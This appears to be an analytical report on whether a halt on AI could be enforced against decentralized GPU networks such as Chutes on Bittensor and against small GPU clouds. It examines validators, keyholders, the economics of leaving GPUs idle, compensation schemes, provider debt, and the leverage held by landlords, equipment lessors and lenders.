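Customers pay Chutes and send requests to its programming interface, the address other software uses to reach the service. Whoever runs the interface can refuse a customer or remove a model for everyone. The Chutes team already makes such decisions. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reports that the team is moving the service to secure hardware and that models incompatible with it are dropping off the platform.

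A validator then passes the request to a host. On most subnets, hosts find validators through the blockchain, but Chutes hosts have to manually list the validators they will work for. Chutes considers running a validator on its subnet so complex and expensive that it hopes most validators will delegate the job, so probably very few organisations run one. Hosts also download their software images through these validators. If the validators went offline, the hosts' machines would still work but would get no requests from Chutes customers.

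The host's own software chooses which models to load. A GPU can't earn anything until it passes a test calculation that uses 95 per cent of its memory, which makes it hard to present a small GPU as a large one. Hosts need complete servers with fixed internet addresses, so they can't use machines rented through Vast.ai or Runpod. Chutes expects many hosts to rent from ordinary clouds and mentions Latitude and Massed Compute as possible GPU suppliers. These clouds can disconnect a host just as they can any other tenant. Some of Chutes' capacity therefore belongs to companies that a halt would have to reach anyway.

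Chutes encrypts the traffic so that only the chosen GPU can read it, and the planned secure hardware should hide even more from the host and the data centre. The gateway has access to much more information than either. Chutes labels each output token with a code that identifies the exact model and version, so its records could help inspectors find every host running a particular model.

Chutes pays hosts for the computing time they provided over the previous seven days, plus bounties for being the first to start a model that customers want. If every host running a model stopped, the next host to load it might earn a bounty, which could speed up the shift to other hosts.

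The blockchain issues the tokens. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, it combines the validators' scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake and reducing scores that the majority doesn't support. In the version Lui and Sun describe, miners receive 41 per cent of the new tokens, validators and their backers 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner 18 per cent. Validators whose scores differ from the majority's earn less. If a validator with little stake gave hosts of a banned model a score of zero, it would lose income and the hosts would still be paid, but validators that together hold most of the stake could stop the payments.

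### How many hosts and GPUs

| Network | Reported number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets, March 2023 to February 2025 | Lui and Sun's count from blockchain data |
| Each Bittensor subnet | At most 192 miners and 64 validators | Limit set by the network |
| Chutes | Over 500 GPUs | Its own undated claim |
| io.net | About 564,000 GPUs in total, April 2024 | Its own claim |
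| io.net | About 11,000 GPUs listed and 320 available to rent, April 2024 | Outside check by Martin Shkreli |

One person can have several wallets (accounts on the blockchain), so the first row does not show how many people took part. The limits per subnet, from CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, are more useful for a halt because they cap Chutes at 192 registered miners at a time. Each miner can have many servers, and Chutes advises hosts to add machines to one registration instead of opening several.

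No independent count of Chutes' GPUs seems to exist, and Chutes' own figure of over 500 is probably out of date. ChainCatcher reports that Chutes has more than 400,000 active users and has processed 91 trillion tokens of text, but these figures probably also come from Chutes. The token total equals about three weeks of OpenRouter's traffic in June 2026.

The io.net figures show how unreliable such claims can be. io.net is a GPU marketplace that uses the Solana blockchain. In April 2024, before issuing its token, it was recording hosts' activity to decide who would receive free tokens. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that people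 had offered virtual GPUs for sale and used leaked user IDs to display machines that didn't exist.

Shkreli, an investor and former drug company executive, had meanwhile compared io.net's claims with its public listings. His numbers come from a newsletter, Launchy's *IO.net Drama*, and are not strong evidence by themselves. But io.net's own count of active connections also fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after it tightened security. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* reports that hosts had to restart and update their software before they could reconnect, so some of the missing machines were real. The true number was between the two counts, probably much nearer the lower one.

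The clean-up also showed that io.net had a lot of control over its supposedly decentralized network. Its engineers shut out hundreds of thousands of connections within days, and genuine hosts had to install the new software to reconnect. The engineers could presumably also shut out hosts that ignored a halt.

### Who holds power over Bittensor

Lui and Sun found that the top 1 per cent of wallets held a median of 90 per cent of a subnet's stake. Among validators alone, the median was 66 per cent. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets were enough for a majority of the stake, which means fewer than ten wallets on a subnet with 1,000. Stake was less concentrated on larger and older subnets.

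Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project. Their data stop the day before a major redesign in February 2025, so the shares could be quite different now. Backers can also move their stake to another validator, so an order to one large validator might remove its stake from the network only briefly.

Some of the big validators are known companies that a court could reach. xTAO (2026), which says it runs one of Bittensor's top validators, is a Cayman Islands company listed on a Canadian stock exchange. Yuma, a subsidiary of the American company Digital Currency Group, has more than $200 million staked, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. That would be about 7 per cent of all TAO at the $3 billion market value CVJ.CH gives.

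A majority of stake controls payments on a subnet but not the blockchain itself. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only approved computers can add or finalise blocks, and Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* reports that a single organisation, the Rao Foundation, runs them. Three employees of another organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, hold the keys for changing the blockchain's software. Any two can pause or upgrade the blockchain without a vote. The foundation has not published their names but must know them.

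Bittensor's *Governance* describes a replacement that had been designed but was not yet in use by mid-2026. Two of the three keyholders would still have to approve each change. Up to 32 of the largest validators and subnet owners could then cancel it within one to two days if at least 51 per cent voted against it. If 75 per cent voted in favour, it could take effect almost at once. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* adds that this vote provides no check until the voters' seats are filled. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves aims to decentralize the network fully by about December 2027.

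In April 2026 Covenant AI, which had built several Bittensor subnets, left and called the project "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's subnets. Steeves denied that he can do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Even if he can't, two keyholders could change the software that makes the payments.

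### The stoppage of July 2024

A few people can stop Bittensor's blockchain, and they did so on 2 July 2024. A thief began emptying users' wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC. The Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and by 7:41 it had put the computers that run the blockchain behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. It needed no vote to do this. Transactions were still suspended a day and a half later, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024).

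The thief had stolen about $8 million by uploading a fake version of Bittensor's software to the public site where users download it. The foundation removed the fake. Manifold, a company that runs a subnet, reports in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that it also worked with the operators of a "bridge", a service for moving tokens to another blockchain, to trap some of the stolen money. So several organisations had enough control to act within hours, even though the network has no formal owner.

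The stoppage is weaker evidence that someone could stop inference, because it froze the ledger, and miners' GPUs are separate machines that can answer requests without it. If someone froze the blockchain today, Chutes could probably keep serving customers for a while, with hosts working in the hope of being paid later. The foundation was also protecting its own users from theft, and it might resist a government order to stop a service those users wanted.

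Bittensor's blockchain might still be stoppable if it had more block producers. Bittensor plans to let holders of staked TAO choose the producers, much as token holders do on Cosmos Hub, another blockchain. In September 2026, Cosmos Hub's validators stopped it for over 24 hours to trap stolen money, according to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*. With more producers, more people would have to agree to a stop, which could be hard to arrange if some of them live in countries that oppose an AI halt.

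### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The US government tested its power over a system much harder to control than a token-paid inference network in August 2022, when the Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' deposits so that others can't easily trace the withdrawals. The Treasury said the programs had been used to launder more than $7 billion. The developers had given up their ability to change the programs in 2020, so nobody could switch them off.

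*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that Tornado Cash transactions fell by 72 per cent. Average weekly deposits dropped from 1,184 to 307 and stayed low through the end of 2023. The main websites for using Tornado Cash had gone offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transactions involving it. People could still use the programs directly, but many evidently didn't.

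The users who stayed with Tornado Cash after the sanctions kept it working. After an initial wave of withdrawals, the amount it held recovered, and in all but the largest category of deposits it rose above its earlier average. The recovery mattered because a mixer hides people better when it holds more deposits. The sanctions applied mainly to Americans, so some of the remaining use was probably legal.

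Ethereum's operators cooperated with the sanctions less than its users did. Specialised firms called builders choose which transactions go into each block, and twelve of them built about 79 per cent of all blocks. The share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. After a court ruled in the Treasury's favour in August 2023, some large builders began leaving these transactions out. Two builders soon built more than half of the blocks that still included them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that legal clarity mattered a lot and that Ethereum's resistance to censorship was surprisingly fragile.

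The others kept including Tornado Cash transactions even though blocks with them paid lower fees, and the study attributes their choice to principle. Some hosts on an AI network might defy a halt for similar reasons, but it would cost them far more, since a GPU server costs thousands of dollars a month and including a transaction in a block costs a builder almost nothing.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by imposing the sanctions. Sanctions law let it block property, and the court decided that programs nobody can own, control or change are not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The New York Fed's data end before either event, so they cannot show whether users came back.

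Bittensor would have trouble using the same defence while two keyholders can rewrite its software. The hosts' servers and the computers that run the gateway are also ordinary property. A halt would probably need its own law anyway, and legislators could write it to cover the operators as well as the code.

### What would be left running

Whoever runs the Chutes gateway could end its public service today, and the Rao Foundation or two keyholders could stop the payments, so the claim that nobody can switch off a token-paid network is mostly wrong for Chutes. The claim is more plausible for the hosts, because no single order reaches all of them and they can keep the open-weight models they have downloaded.

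Bittensor's code is also open source, so anyone could start a new blockchain with it. They would still need a gateway, customers and a token that people were willing to buy. The booters that reopened after police seizures lost most of their visitors, and a copied network might have the same trouble.

Networks without a gateway are harder to stop. Akash, for example, rents out computing power rather than selling AI output. Customers describe the machine they need, hosts bid for the job, and the customer sends software directly to the host. The blockchain records the rental and handles payment. Stopping it would block new rentals and payments but would not switch off any GPUs, so authorities would have to act against the hosts or their data centres.

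### If the token lost its value

Authorities could also try to cut off the hosts' income, for instance by ordering exchanges to stop trading the token. This could work well on Chutes if its hosts depend heavily on new tokens. According to the website Own Your Mind, paying users received 50 to 300 times as much computing as their fees covered, and new tokens made up the difference. This estimate is unverified and could quickly become outdated if prices change.

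A rough calculation shows how many GPUs the tokens can support:

GPUs supported = (tokens paid to hosts per hour × token price) / cost of a GPU per hour

Bittensor has issued about 3,600 TAO a day since December 2025. CVJ.CH puts Chutes' share at 9.3 per cent. If Chutes' hosts receive 41 per cent of that, they earn about 137 TAO a day, or 5.7 an hour. At the April 2026 price of $294 and a cost of $2 per GPU per hour, that would pay for about 840 GPUs. The estimate is crude because Bittensor now pays hosts in each subnet's own token, which has a separate price.

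| Fall in the token's price | GPUs the tokens could pay for |
|---|---|
| None | 840 |
| 15% | 710 |
| 50% | 420 |
| 90% | 84 |

The number of GPUs falls in proportion to the token price but doesn't drop to zero, because hosts share a fixed supply of new tokens. When some hosts leave, the rest each get a larger share. If the price halved and half the GPUs left, the remaining hosts would earn as much per GPU as before. The seven-day pay period also discourages hosts from quitting over a brief price drop, since they would have to build up their share again when they returned.

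If the token's price fell, hosts who rent their servers would leave first, because they have a monthly bill. A host who owns an H100 might spend only about 15 cents an hour on electricity, so a token payment that started at $2 an hour would cover it until the price had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Most owners would probably leave well before then, since they could earn more by renting the GPU elsewhere in the tight market of 2026. A collapse of the token would therefore shrink Chutes but leave the hardware in use, possibly running the same models for customers who pay in dollars.

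## Why a small provider might keep running during a voluntary halt

Owners who leave Chutes can rent the same GPUs to somebody else, but they would earn nothing from them if they joined a voluntary halt. Switching off the machines would save little except electricity, because owners have already bought the hardware or owe money on it, and they would still have to pay rent and wages. A provider therefore loses money by joining the halt whenever customers would pay more than the cost of running the machines.

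### What an idle week costs

The income a provider gives up is:

income given up = GPUs × hours × (rental price − running cost)

Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s, all rented at $2 an hour. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $0.14 an hour. Shutting them all down for a 168-hour week would lose the provider about $312,000 in rent, after subtracting the electricity saved.

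A fine deters the provider only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is larger than the $312,000 the provider earns in a week. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $312,000 / 0.2, or about $1.56 million. The threshold is the same if the provider faces a 20 per cent chance of detection each week and keeps running until it is detected, because it would then run for five weeks on average and earn $1.56 million.

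Two dollars is a low price for late 2026:

| H100 price per hour | Basis | Income given up in a week | Fine needed at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Illustration | $312,000 | $1.56 million |
| $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals, mid-October | $437,000 | $2.18 million |
| $2.95 | Price index, 28 November | $472,000 | $2.36 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October | $570,000 | $2.85 million |

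The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which warns against comparing them directly because they use different data. The advertised price is probably too high for this purpose, since a provider earns it only while someone is renting the machine. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the November figure without naming the index.

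The same November report puts the H200 at $6.88 an hour. A provider with a thousand of them would forgo about $1.13 million in an idle week. One H200 server can run DeepSeek V4 Pro, so some of the machines best suited to large open-weight models are also among the most expensive to leave idle. A marketplace host with eight H100s would give up only about $2,500 a week at $2 an hour per GPU. A modest fine would exceed that loss, but someone would have to find the host to impose it.

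Confiscation would be a much stronger threat than a fine. At the price quoted with the draft treaty, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, so a 1 per cent weekly chance of losing them would roughly cancel out the income from them. A voluntary halt has neither penalty, so only customers, investors or the owners' own opinion of the halt could deter a provider.

### Higher prices as others stop

The first providers to stop would make it more profitable for the rest to continue. Even without a halt, H100 rents rose 35 per cent and H200 rents 160 per cent between January and October 2026, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. CoreWeave said that rents for its older chips rose by 30 to 50 per cent in a single quarter (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026).

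A simple model of demand gives an idea of what a halt could add:

new price = old price × (share of capacity still running)^(−1/e)

Here e measures how readily customers cut back. If e is 1, customers as a group spend the same amount whatever the price. If e is 2, they cut back more sharply as prices rise. The table starts from $2.95 and shows what 1,000 H100s would earn in a week after paying for power:

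| Capacity halted | Price if e = 1 | Weekly gain | Price if e = 2 | Weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.95 | $0.47 million | $2.95 | $0.47 million |
| 50% | $5.90 | $0.97 million | $4.17 | $0.68 million |
| 90% | $29.50 | $4.9 million | $9.33 | $1.5 million |

The value of e is unknown, and few customers could pay $29.50 for long. But a price of $9.33 is plausible, since Google was already paying SpaceX about $11.50 per GPU per hour in July, probably for newer chips.

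Providers with long contracts would gain less because their prices are already fixed. In October, a Chinese provider quoted about 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per GPU per hour for a five-year rental of 128 servers, each with eight H100s, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That rate would stay the same however scarce GPUs became. Owners who rent by the hour, including marketplace hosts, have the most to gain.

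Prices could also fall if the halt applied to AI developers but not to GPU clouds. If developers responsible for 40 per cent of demand stopped renting, and e were 1, the H100 price would drop to $1.77 an hour. Renting out 1,000 of them would still bring in about $274,000 a week after power costs, so a provider would earn more by finding new customers than by switching off.

One possible remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each provider promises to stop only if companies with, say, 95 per cent of capacity do the same. This protects providers from stopping alone. But the pledge would take effect just when capacity was scarcest, so a provider could earn the most by breaking it then.

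A small provider can also excuse itself by saying, truthfully, that its GPUs add almost nothing to total computing power. The average company in the smallest group in SemiAnalysis's count has about 0.04 per cent of rented capacity. This excuse fails if the halt is meant to stop every copy of a model.

### Paying small providers to stop

Governments, or the companies calling for the halt, could instead pay small providers for their lost income. The companies outside the largest 26 or so have the equivalent of 500,000 to 1 million H100s, on the earlier assumptions. If all of them were rented out, the cost would be:

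| Payment per H100-equivalent | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.86 an hour ($2 less power) | $156–312 million | $8–16 billion |
| $2.81 an hour ($2.95 less power) | $236–472 million | $12–25 billion |

The highest of these figures is less than the $37 billion to $39 billion that CoreWeave alone expected to invest in 2026. A group of rich governments could afford the payments, and the largest AI companies probably could too.

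Compensation payments could cost considerably more if the small providers have mostly new hardware. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in November and counts as about 2.25 H100s, so each H100-equivalent earned about $4.23 an hour. At that rate, compensating owners of the equivalent of a million H100s would cost around $700 million a week. Payments would also have to rise with market prices, because an owner who accepted $1.86 an hour at the start of a halt would have good reason to reconsider when customers began offering $6.

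Buying the hardware could be cheaper than compensating its owners through a long halt. At the 2025 price of $31,250 per H100, compensation would equal the purchase price after 100 weeks at $1.86 an hour, or 66 weeks at $2.81. The buyer could then remove the machines, so nobody would have to keep checking that they were off. But owners might refuse to sell at that price if they expected to earn more by waiting.

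Any compensation scheme needs inspectors. Full compensation of $312,000 a week would remove the reason to keep running openly, but a provider could run in secret and collect both the compensation and the rent. If a provider that was caught lost that week's compensation, the fine needed to deter it would fall only from $1.56 million to $1.25 million. People would also claim compensation for GPUs that don't exist. io.net said it attracted about 1.8 million fake GPUs when it was deciding who should get free tokens.

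### Debt in late 2026

Debt limits how long a provider can afford to be idle. It does not change how much the provider gains by running, because the provider owes the lender the same amount either way.

Suppose the owner of the 1,000 H100s borrowed $25 million of the $31 million they cost, at 15 per cent interest, with the principal due in equal instalments over five years. In the first year, the owner would owe about $72,000 a week in interest and $96,000 in principal. With $2 million in the bank and no income, it could make those payments for about 12 weeks, or less if it also had to pay rent and wages.

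The large neoclouds borrow in a similar way. Dagens PS, summarising The Economist in September, put the debt of the five largest listed ones at about $61 billion, four times as much as a year before, plus another $18 billion in operating leases. Their combined revenue over the previous twelve months was about $18 billion. Interest was around a fifth of revenue at Nebius and a quarter at CoreWeave. Ten listed neoclouds together had $100 billion of debt, including $57 billion issued in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). Only two of the ten were profitable.

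CoreWeave has little financial slack. For July to September, it reported $3.66 billion in revenue and $207 million in operating income, but $846 million in interest (CoreWeave, 2026). It expected to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest over the next three months. Nebius was in better financial shape, with a loss of $37.5 million on revenue of $981 million, according to RTTNews' *Nebius Posts Narrower Loss In Q3* (2026).

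Investors became more worried during November. CNA reported in the middle of the month that CoreWeave's bonds yielded nearly 15 per cent and Nebius's convertible bonds more than 12 per cent. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so a high yield means that investors doubt they will get their money back. The bonds' prices fell after Nvidia, which had supported many neoclouds, removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He was back within weeks, but CoreWeave's bonds kept falling, and one issue yielded 17.91 per cent by 25 November, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie*, a German market report.

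CoreWeave would struggle to get through a long halt without help. At the end of September it had a little over $4 billion in cash, according to the same report. That would cover its interest for about 11 months, but it also has wages and rent to pay, and almost $11 billion of its debt falls due in 2027, according to *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes. It could not count on borrowing more. In October, the head of Nebius said that debt markets and loans secured on assets had temporarily dried up for neoclouds, Asianet Newsable reported, although his company had just obtained $3.5 billion from Citi.

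Estimates of the risk of default differ widely. Credit Benchmark gave Kulp a figure of 4.8 per cent a year for neoclouds, which would mean that about 22 per cent default within five years. In October, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a chance of more than 60 per cent over five years, or about 17 per cent a year. That price probably overstates the true chance, because it covers one heavily indebted company and includes a reward for the seller's risk. Credit Benchmark's figure is an average drawn from banks' data and could be slow to reflect a sudden change.

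A company close to default is hard to deter with a fine. If a month without income would bankrupt it, it may choose to keep running and accept a penalty a year later.

These are all large companies, and there is much less information about small ones. The small firms that borrowed probably got worse terms, since investors told CNA that credit would become scarcer for weaker borrowers. But some small providers have no debt, such as a marketplace host who paid cash for a few GPUs, and they could switch off for months without going bankrupt. Burch and Margulies (2026) describe a wave of much smaller neoclouds entering the business, including the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer. A firm with income from another trade can wait out a halt more easily than one that only rents out GPUs.

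### Reasons a provider might stop anyway

The calculation so far assumes that a provider can always find customers, but many neoclouds depend on a few very large ones. Microsoft and Nvidia provided 77 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to S&P Global. CoreWeave's customers have since become more varied, but The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reported that Meta has committed to spend $35 billion with it through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion. Nscale and Lambda depend on Anthropic in the same way, through 2026 commitments worth about $80 billion together. If OpenAI or Anthropic joined a halt, much of the hardware at these companies would sit idle even if the providers themselves had not decided to stop.

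Whether a provider's GPUs stayed idle during a halt would depend on who was paying for them. Large customers often commit to pay for capacity in advance, and a provider whose customer keeps paying can leave the GPUs idle at no loss and save on electricity. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September and expected about $9 billion in deposits and prepayments within three months. Nebius said that prepayments on its latest agreements covered more than the full cost of the equipment. Nvidia has also promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032.

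But these contracts make it expensive for the provider to stop on its own. The $132.5 billion CoreWeave counts depends on it delivering the service and keeping it available. CoreWeave might still get paid if Meta stops using the GPUs, but probably not if CoreWeave switches them off while Meta wants them. A marketplace host can be in a similar position, since TensorDock charges hosts five times a machine's hourly earnings for a long unplanned outage. Organizers of a voluntary halt would therefore do better to recruit the customers first and ask them to keep paying.

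If a customer that halts also stops paying, the provider has a strong reason to look for a new tenant. In November that would have been easy for CoreWeave, whose chief executive said that waiting buyers would take all of its capacity. It would be harder if several of the biggest developers stopped on the same day. KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report, notes that some lenders depend heavily on a handful of customers to honour and renew their contracts. A halt by those customers could therefore leave a provider short of both tenants and credit.

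Concern for its reputation could also lead a provider to stop. At $2 an hour, 1,000 H100s bring in about $16 million a year after power. If defying a halt cost the provider a tenth of that in lost business over the following year, it would lose about $1.6 million, roughly what it could earn by running for five weeks. The damage to its reputation could therefore outweigh the profit from defying a short halt, but not a long one. Nscale and Lambda, which are preparing to sell shares to the public according to IT-Online, have more to lose from a scandal than a little-known company. Some customers, however, would think better of a provider that stayed open.

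Liability is a more serious worry if the halt responds to a specific danger. A provider that kept a model running after a public warning would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. One large claim could cost more than years of rental income. However, a victim would have to trace the harm to that provider's machines, and a company with few assets and large debts has little to pay damages with.

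Providers might also stop to avoid stricter laws. This motive is stronger for a big company than for a small one, because politicians would notice if CoreWeave refused. A new law would bind all the small providers, including those that had stopped voluntarily, so each could keep running and leave it to the others to persuade politicians that no law was needed.

Some owners would believe the danger was real and switch off, but nobody can predict how many. If 90 per cent of the 183 tracked companies outside the top 26 switched off, about 18 would still be running and charging higher prices than before.

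### The pledges made so far

Most companies that have made voluntary AI safety commitments are very large. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

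None of those measures requires a company to stop anything, so the six companies gave up little by signing compared with what a GPU cloud would give up in a halt. The six are also few enough to watch one another, and the press reports on them constantly. No company whose main business is renting out GPUs took part, though xAI and Google both rent out some. The accord is therefore weak evidence about how even the large neoclouds would respond to a call for a halt, and weaker evidence about the small ones.

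Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A small GPU provider never has a significant lead over its rivals, and its customers can replace it far more easily than a leading model. If Anthropic, a company founded around AI safety, will not promise to pause while its rivals carry on, a small cloud with weekly loan payments is unlikely to do so. The comparison is limited because Anthropic was deciding whether to delay new models, and its change of policy does not rule out joining a halt that covers everyone.

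Developers can also pause more cheaply than GPU clouds. When OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra in August, it could keep selling access to its existing models, whereas a small cloud that switches off its GPUs usually has nothing else to sell.

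## What landlords, equipment lessors and lenders can do to a GPU cloud

A small cloud that keeps running during a halt still needs a building with a lot of power, and often leased GPUs or borrowed money. Its landlord, equipment lessor or lender could therefore shut it down. But their contracts exist mainly to protect their income, and a cloud that is still running can usually pay its bills.

### Landlords

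Colocation contracts vary and many are confidential, but they commonly let the landlord suspend service if the tenant doesn't pay, breaks the building's rules or endangers other tenants. A technician can then cut the power or the network in minutes. To end the contract, the landlord normally has to give notice and allow the tenant time to fix the problem, often about 30 days.

These contracts usually forbid illegal use as well. An ordered halt would make it illegal to run the banned systems, so the landlord could cut off a tenant that ignored the order. Under a voluntary halt, a tenant that carried on would be breaking no law, so the landlord would have no such right and could owe damages if it cut the tenant's power.

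The landlord also has to know what the tenant is doing. If a halt covers all AI work, the power meter will show that the tenant's GPUs are still busy. If the halt covers only one model, the meter can't show whether the tenant is running it, and the landlord, like a marketplace, might have to cut off permitted work too.

Evicting a GPU cloud can be expensive, because the landlord loses the rent until it finds another tenant, which may well be another GPU cloud. Hyperscale Data (2026), a small American landlord, has a ten-year contract to house 20 megawatts of equipment for an unnamed Californian neocloud. It expects the contract to bring in more than $1.2 billion if the tenant uses both of its five-year extensions, or about $3 million per megawatt per year.

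### Megaspeed and its landlords

Megaspeed International, a GPU cloud in Singapore, lost two landlords in 2026. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. Its largest site by far was in Malaysia, in a building run by Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns. Nvidia had seen vast quantities of its AI servers there in late 2025.

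In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders in a letter that another cloud company, Zenlayer, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) cites people familiar with the letter, which gave no reason for the change. Bridge had good reason to care what its lenders thought, because it had a $2.8 billion loan, needed steady rent to support its borrowing, and was starting to ask banks to lend it more.

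Nobody has said publicly what happened to the servers. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, the figure used earlier for an H100 and its cooling, 68.4 megawatts could power about 49,000 of them. Megaspeed may have moved its machines elsewhere, or Zenlayer may have taken them over in the same building, so Bridge's change of tenant did not necessarily take any computing power out of use. In early 2026, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit at the request of the United States and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs.

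Megaspeed's removal also led US banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian site to tighten the wording of their loan documents, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The banks wanted to limit their legal risk if a borrower or its tenants broke US law.

On 23 November, the United States put Megaspeed and several related companies on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of advanced technology to them. DayOne, a data-centre company, rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. On 24 November, DayOne began contacting its lenders, and it told them that it would formally end the tenancy within 90 days. The US government had given data-centre operators the same period to obtain licences under a new export rule.

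The Malaysian government also responded on 24 November, saying its investment agency would notify every data-centre operator in the country of the listing and advise them not to house, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. One notice could reach the whole industry, but it was only advice. The government also promised action against anyone who had broken the law.

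A third landlord, YTL, may have been involved. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It said it supplied customers with space, power, cooling and connectivity, in compliance with Malaysian law and US trade controls.

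DayOne therefore decided within a day but gave itself 90 days to act, a period that ends on 22 February 2027 if counted from 24 November. That is long enough for a tenant to find another building and move thousands of servers, and a model's weights can be transferred in under half an hour. DayOne has not said whether Speedmatrix's machines will keep running in the meantime. Ending a tenancy in the ordinary way is far too slow for an emergency, so authorities would have to order landlords to suspend service at once.

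Most tenants would probably get more time than Speedmatrix did. The case was front-page news in November, and DayOne, which hoped to sell shares in the United States in 2027, needed to remove every link to Megaspeed to win back investors. A landlord with an obscure tenant and no plans to raise money would be under much less pressure.

### Equipment lessors

Some AI companies lease their GPUs. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a company set up to buy Nvidia GPUs for xAI's Colossus 2 cluster and lease them to xAI for five years. Investors were to provide about $7.5 billion and lenders $12.5 billion. Since xAI doesn't own these GPUs, it cannot sell them or use them as collateral for a loan.

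A lessor can normally take its equipment back if the customer stops paying or seriously breaks the lease. Under the commercial code that nearly all US states have adopted, the lessor may do this without going to court if it can avoid a confrontation. The code also allows a lessor or a secured lender to make the equipment unusable where it stands. That could be very useful in a halt, because nobody would need to move or store thousands of servers.

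The servers are behind locked doors in a data centre, so the lessor needs the landlord's help to get in. If the customer resists, the lessor has to ask a court for an order, which can take weeks. None of this applies to a customer that pays on time and obeys the law. Joining a voluntary halt could even increase a small cloud's risk of losing its GPUs, because it might run out of money and miss a lease payment.

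A lessor that recovers GPUs will usually want to lease or sell them to someone else. So repossession ends one company's use of the machines but doesn't keep them switched off, unless the halt also binds the lessor and the next customer.

### What the loan agreements allow

The most detailed public examples of GPU-backed loans come from CoreWeave. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), dated 15 May, lets a subsidiary borrow up to $3.1 billion, mostly to buy equipment. Keeping the equipment and the debt in a separate company makes it easier for lenders to claim the equipment if the rest of CoreWeave gets into financial trouble.

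Customer contracts matter to the lenders as much as the chips do. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back another CoreWeave loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). For a different loan, CoreWeave transferred part of its OpenAI contract to one of the borrowing companies, according to terms published by Boardroom Alpha, a financial data site.

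A loan agreement also contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave. The headings of a 2024 loan agreement, reproduced in CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), include compliance with laws, access for inspections, the serial numbers of the equipment and the borrower's most important contracts. In an ordered halt, a borrower that kept its GPUs running would probably break its promise to obey the law, and its lenders could act against it. In a voluntary halt, however, a borrower that switched off its GPUs could break its customer contracts, lose the income that repays the loan, and default.

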